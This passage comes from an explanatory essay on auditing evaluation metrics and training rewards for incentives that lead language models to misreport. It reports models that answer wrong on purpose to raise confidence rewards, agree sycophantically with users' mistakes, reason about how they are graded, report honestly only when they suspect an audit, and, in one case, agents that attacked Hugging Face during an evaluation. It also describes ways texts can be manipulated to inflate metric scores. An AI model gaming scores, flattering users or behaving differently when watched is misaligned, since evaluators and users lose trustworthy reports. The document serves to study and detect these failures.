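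Noise is a poor explanation for the statement-level score's results, because the score missed only three degradations, all of them texts written from weak context. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the statements for this score, and manipulations fooled the same model when it served as a judge, so the improvement comes from the question the model was given and not from a better model.

The statement-level score agrees less with people than the best judge does (0.28 compared with 0.48), so a judge is better for estimating what people would think of ordinary texts. Resistance to manipulation matters more when developers train on the score or compete for a high one. An evaluator can use both scores and look closely at any model that improves on the judge's score but not on the statement-level one.

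### Grading stronger models

Peer prediction may be especially useful when no trustworthy judge is as capable as the models being graded. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had a small "expert" model predict one model's answer with and without seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is how much seeing its answer raises the log probability the expert gives to the first model's answer, as in GEM. A well-informed model can help the expert predict even other models' mistakes, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

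In one experiment, researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then checked whether the scores separated the two groups. LLM judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. It took more processor time, at 20 to 80 hours for one run on 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

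The deceptive models followed fixed instructions and weren't trying to game the score. The theoretical guarantee also covers only a model that deceives alone. If several models agree on the same false answers, each one's answer helps predict the others', and Qiu and colleagues leave this problem largely open.

### How far the guarantee goes

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, but a metric only estimates it. Suppose the expected score is within ε of the true value for both honest and manipulated texts. A manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε, because the honest text's score might be ε too low and the manipulated text's ε too high. If ε is 0.1, the review that scored 0.40 could reach 0.60. The statement-level score has a tighter limit of ε, because its expected value never exceeds the true mutual information, so the manipulated text's expected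 score can't be too high. But nobody knows how large ε is for texts written to exploit the metric.

A metric can pass a fixed set of tests and still be open to manipulation. Xu and colleagues had models rephrase reviews and found no significant increase in GEM's score. *Scoring Rules!* repeated the test with a prompt that also let the model reorganize the review, and GEM's score rose on ICLR reviews. The increase was only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, but a small change to the prompt was enough to make GEM fail. The paper recommends tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score.

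Robertson and Koyejo describe, but did not test, an attack that packs a text with details from the source whether or not they help the reader. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the added details are new information rather than a rewording of the existing text.

The statement-level score may have a similar weakness, since it doesn't penalize claims that match nothing in the reference. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to one diagnosis and 30% to another, and the reference states the correct one. If the model names only the more likely diagnosis, its answer supports the reference statement 70% of the time. If it lists both as likely, a lenient checker might count the statement as supported every time. An auditor could test this by adding plausible alternatives to every answer.

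Mutual information also depends on the references. Robertson and Koyejo stress that their metric measures information shared with peers, not correctness. If only one reviewer notices a fatal error in a proof and the references don't mention it, that reviewer gets no credit for finding it. Xu and colleagues warn that if all the reference reviews came from GPT-4o, their metric might unfairly rank GPT-4o first.

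### The share of supported claims

Other metrics check a text's claims against a source of facts. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes one of these, FActScore, which splits a text into short factual claims. It then computes the text's *factual precision*, the share of those claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

Suppose a prompt instructs a model to write a biography that includes every fact to which it assigns a probability of at least 50%. Five facts qualify, with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 70%, 60% and 50%. If the model states all five, its expected precision is 73%. If it states only the most likely one, its expected precision is 95%. A biography that says only that its subject was born and had parents tells the reader nothing new but would score 100%, for a misreport gain of 27 percentage points.

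Xu and colleagues found the same incentive in BARTScore, a similarity metric with separate versions for precision and *recall* (the share of relevant content that a text covers). Deleting every other sentence of a review raised the precision score by 0.63 standard deviations and barely changed the recall score.

*Core* (2024) shows that popular precision metrics give high scores to obvious or repetitive texts. Its fix is to select informative claims before calculating precision, so a model gains less by repeating itself or stating trivia. The model in the example would still do best by stating only the informative fact it is most sure of.

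Checking claims one by one can also miss errors in how they are combined. *Merging Facts* describes a paragraph that mixes up two people called Dick Hanley, a football player and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the paragraph scores 100%. An auditor can also test whether a metric gives a text a higher score when it says it is accurate, by adding a sentence that contains no facts about the subject. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) uses "The summary entails information in the document" for this test.

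The usual way to stop a model from saying too little is to reward recall as well. An evaluator can set a target of K supported facts and take the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a text makes N claims and S of them are supported, with S no greater than K, precision is S/N and recall is S/K. The combined score is

F = 2S/(N + K)

With a target of ten facts, the model's expected score is 0.49 if it states all five facts and 0.17 if it states only the one it is most sure of, so leaving facts out no longer raises its score.

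This formula has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, so it has the same flaw. The threshold for adding a claim is F/2, or 24% in this example, so the model would raise its expected score by adding a sixth claim to which it assigns a probability of only 30%. The repair removes the incentive to say too little but rewards including claims that are probably false.

An evaluator can avoid both problems by scoring each claim separately, giving 1 point if it is supported and subtracting 3 if it isn't. The threshold for stating a claim is then 75%, so the model would state the two facts it believes at 95% and 90%, for an expected total of 1.4 points, and leave out the rest. Repetition and trivia would still earn points, so the evaluator has to give credit only for distinct claims on a list of relevant facts, while penalizing false claims wherever they appear.

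## Testing whether optimized models misreport

A misreport that raises a model's score matters only if training or selection on that score produces models that make it. An auditor can check this in two stages. First, the auditor alters a finished model's reports and measures how each change affects its score. Second, the auditor trains or selects models on the metric, then uses a different score to see whether they became less honest.

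### Altering a finished model's reports

The auditor saves a model's answers, abstentions and stated confidence on a set of questions, and a short program applies one change at a time. It might set every stated confidence to the same number, replace each abstention with the model's best guess, or have another model reword hedged replies more firmly. The shared confidence number should come from the model's accuracy on other questions, because its accuracy on the same questions can only be calculated with their answer key. The rewording test needs the same control for polish as the tests of automatic judges.

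Both versions answer the same questions, so the paired test described earlier works for most scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated over a set of questions rather than for each one, so the auditor can instead redraw the set at random, with repeats, a thousand times and recalculate both versions' ECE each time. If the altered version has the lower ECE in nearly every redrawn set, its lead is probably not due to chance.

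Published results often allow a rough version of this test. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model trained only on correctness had an ECE and a squared error of 0.37 each. Replacing its stated confidence with its accuracy, 63%, for every answer would bring the ECE to about zero and the squared error to 0.23. The model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.03 and a squared error of 0.21, so a constant confidence could have produced most of the improvement. But its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.5 for any constant, so it had also learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones.

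Prompting GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA in effect tested what happens when a model stops abstaining. The model's accuracy rose, but under a metric with a penalty of 1 for each error, its score would have fallen from about −5 to about −55.

For the second stage, the auditor trains two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the metric under audit and one with a truthful metric. The auditor then tests both copies on new questions, using a separate honesty score such as the Brier score for stated confidence, to see whether training on the audited metric made the model's reports worse. To test whether selecting models by the metric also favors misreporting, the auditor ranks saved checkpoints by the metric and checks whether the top-ranked ones have worse honesty scores than the rest.

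### Adding a proper score to the reward

Damani and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) or mathematics, then tested each version on similar questions and on other subjects.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
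| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

With correctness-only training on HotpotQA, the model went from expressing a little doubt to practically none, even though its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers. That share was 0.60 before training, above the model's ECE, and 0.37 after, equal to it, so the ECE fell because the model got fewer answers wrong. The reward ignored stated confidence, so the model gained nothing by misreporting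 it, and the loss of doubt was a side effect of training.

The training reward improved calibration much more than the prompt did. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar subjects, where the ECE was still above 0.2, which is large. When the trained model gave several incompatible answers to the same question on these subjects, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. An auditor can check for this inconsistency without an answer key. A version that first imitated 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was better calibrated on unfamiliar subjects, with an ECE of 0.18. However, its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained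 model.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) fixed the answers first and rewarded only the confidence, using a logarithmic score, so that the reward wouldn't affect the answers. On the trivia questions used for training, Llama-3-8B's ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, its ECE didn't improve (0.28 before, 0.29 after), but its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

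A probe of the model's internal activations had an ECE of 0.019 on the trivia questions, slightly better than the trained model's, but 0.48 on the common-sense questions. An auditor who uses a probe to estimate beliefs should therefore test it on each new subject before treating a difference between the probe's estimate and the model's report as a misreport.

### When training finds the misreport

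The clearest evidence that training can lead a model to misreport comes from rewards that favor deliberately wrong answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with a range of rewards. When they scored only the stated confidence, with either the Brier or the logarithmic score, Qwen2.5-3B ended up answering almost no questions correctly on any of four question sets.

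Other rewards added a point for each right answer but weighted the confidence score differently. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source texts removed. The second column, derived from the reward formulas, gives the most a model could gain on a question, in expectation, by answering wrong on purpose and stating a confidence near 0%.

| Reward | Largest gain | Easy | Medium | Hard |
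|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier score | 0 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic score | 0.001 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | 0.125 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic score | 0.31 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where a wrong answer improves the score most. It sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

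In theory, the third reward gives the model an incentive to misreport, but training didn't teach the model to exploit it. A deliberately wrong answer raises the expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is below about 1.3%, and then by at most a thousandth of a point. An auditor can reasonably tolerate an incentive that small.

Training also missed some larger gains. Under the doubled Brier score, accuracy fell to zero on the DeepMath set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another set, BigMath, or on the original HotpotQA. On BigMath's hard problems, the model was right only 32% of the time, so it could have gained by answering many of them wrong.

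Average accuracy may explain the difference. Under this reward, a model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones gains by answering everything wrong if it would otherwise get fewer than half right. With correctness-only training, accuracy averaged over the difficulty groups was 45% on DeepMath and 42% on the altered HotpotQA, where models learned to misreport. It was 68% on BigMath and 66% on the original HotpotQA, where a model would have had to identify the hard questions to gain from misreporting. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open. If this explanation is right, a simple misreport that increases reward on average is more dangerous than one that increases it only on certain questions, and a harder test could turn the second kind into the first.

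### When a truthful reward isn't enough

A strictly proper reward can be too weak to make a model honest. Tan and colleagues designed one, called Overconfidence-1000, that penalizes exaggeration only lightly. A model that believes its answer is 70% likely to be right but states 100% scores 0.0085 points lower on average than if it had stated 70%. Under the Brier score, the difference is 0.09. On BigMath, models trained with Overconfidence-1000 remained overconfident, while those trained with the Brier score were well calibrated. An auditor should therefore check not only that a reward is strictly proper but also how many points a model loses for a typical exaggeration.

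The training algorithm can also change what a reward encourages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice, has the model produce a group of responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The standard version divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division can remove a proper score's incentive for honest reporting when every response in the group predicts the same uncertain event.

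Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a group contains two reports, 70% and 80%. Under the logarithmic score, the 80% report scores 0.13 higher than the 70% report if the event happens and 0.41 lower if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.03 lower, so training should favor 70%. But with only two reports, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes every difference the same size. The 80% report then scores higher 70% of the time and lower by the same amount 30% of the time, so training favors it. Larger groups weaken this effect but don't remove it.

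Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. Its expected calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration. In a simulation with known probabilities, the version with the division learned to report either 1% or 99% for every case.

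A model may also fail to learn honest reports because it hardly ever tries them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model produces. In a simplified model of training, the push toward a confidence level c is

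push = (probability of stating c) × (expected reward for c − average expected reward)

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% scores 0.36 better on average than stating 90% under the Brier score. If a model states 30% once in a thousand tries and 90% otherwise, training pushes it toward the honest report with a strength of only about 0.0004. If it stated each figure half the time, the push would be 0.09, or 250 times as strong.

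After training Qwen3-8B with the Brier reward, Wang and colleagues tested it on an easier and a harder mathematics test. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. To address this, they first show the model examples with a wide range of confidence levels. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target still equals the 60% success rate.

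Adding this step before the same Brier training lowered the ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. The reward was the same in both cases, so the incentive didn't cause the higher calibration error without this step.

Other researchers have changed how the model produces its confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that a better reward can't fix the problems of sampling a number as text, so it trains the confidence directly. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence in a particular answer from confidence stated before answering. It compares confidence stated before answering with the success rate over a group of attempts, which is less noisy than a single result and doesn't change which report is best.

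### Preference training and agreement

Developers also train models on people's preferences, which reward confidence only indirectly. According to Bani-Harouni and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found that standard reward models score answers higher when they state high confidence. Leng and colleagues proposed two fixes that favor high confidence only when it is warranted. In the *Rewarding Doubt* comparison on trivia questions, the two fixes gave ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the 0.35 of an ordinary prompted model.

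However, preference training doesn't always make models' stated confidence less reliable than the probabilities they assign to their answers. Damani and colleagues cite a finding by Tian and colleagues that stated confidence was the better calibrated of the two after such training.

There is more evidence on *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training increases it. Their idealized version of training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 1 point more than correcting it, training with β = 1 raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to 0.68,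 which is a probability of 40%. With β = 2, the probability reaches 65%. Training has much less effect on a model that almost never agrees with such mistakes at the start.

Agreement does not necessarily get a higher reward just because most raters prefer it. In the Bradley-Terry model, that depends on the average log-odds. Suppose the agreeing reply gets 60% of votes against each of nine corrections but only 1% against an exceptionally good tenth. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so training at low strength would reduce agreement.

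Shapira and colleagues took factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several ordinary replies made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. The same procedure made agreement less common on the remaining prompts. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce agreement with mistakes, though in their experiment a model fully trained on preferences agreed with mistakes more often overall than its predecessor.

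Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as on Arena, but they haven't tested this.

They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would return agreement to 20%. They didn't test the penalty in training, and it requires a program that can reliably detect agreement. A model trained with this penalty might learn to agree in ways the program misses.

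### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

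The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous."

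The metrics used to approve the update had much the same blind spot as the reward. The model generally did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The last step of the audit, a separate honesty score, is meant to catch it.

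OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and several parts of the model changed at once, so the episode can't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. Still, OpenAI's account is unusually direct evidence that a developer can select a more sycophantic model because users approve of it.

Newer models seem to be less sycophantic. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported advances in "minimizing sycophancy." Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page of benchmark results, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version.

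Such scores depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers 46% of the time on average. It cites another in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the result. One of the benchmarks in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts every reply that matches the user's opinion as sycophantic, even though the model might have given the same reply to anyone. SycoDrift, a test described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels whether each claim is valid, so its grader can separate agreement with a valid claim from sycophancy.

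A model that agrees with a user's false claim may be making an honest mistake or responding reasonably to new evidence from the user. An auditor can ask the question first without the user's opinion, then with it, and then again in a fresh conversation with no information about the user. If the model agrees with the user in the second test but returns to its original answer in the third, it probably misreported in the second.

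### When models work out how they are graded

So far, the optimizer has been a training process or a developer, but a model that can guess how an evaluator will score it may find the highest-scoring response itself, even if nobody trained it on that metric. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks one sign of this, which it calls *verbalized metagaming*, where a model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

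A model can guess the scoring rule wrong, so the auditor has to consider the guessed rule as well as the real one. A model with 60% confidence in an answer will give it if the guessed rule has no penalty for errors, even if errors actually lose 3 points and it should abstain. The evaluator might then mistake a wrong guess about the rule for overconfidence.

The auditor can separate the two by asking the same questions under several stated scoring rules and once with no rule. A change in how often the model abstains may be honest, because a higher penalty for wrong answers is a good reason to answer less often, but its stated probability of being right should stay the same. If the model states 70% for an answer when the prompt describes a Brier score and 95% for the same answer when it describes absolute error, at least one of those numbers is a misreport.

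The hardest case is a model that reports honestly only when it suspects an audit. OpenAI warns in its system card that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and advises readers to consider those results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. An auditor can disguise some questions as ordinary requests and compare the model's reports with those from an obvious test. If the disguise works, the comparison can reveal a change in reporting even when the model's written reasoning never mentions grading.
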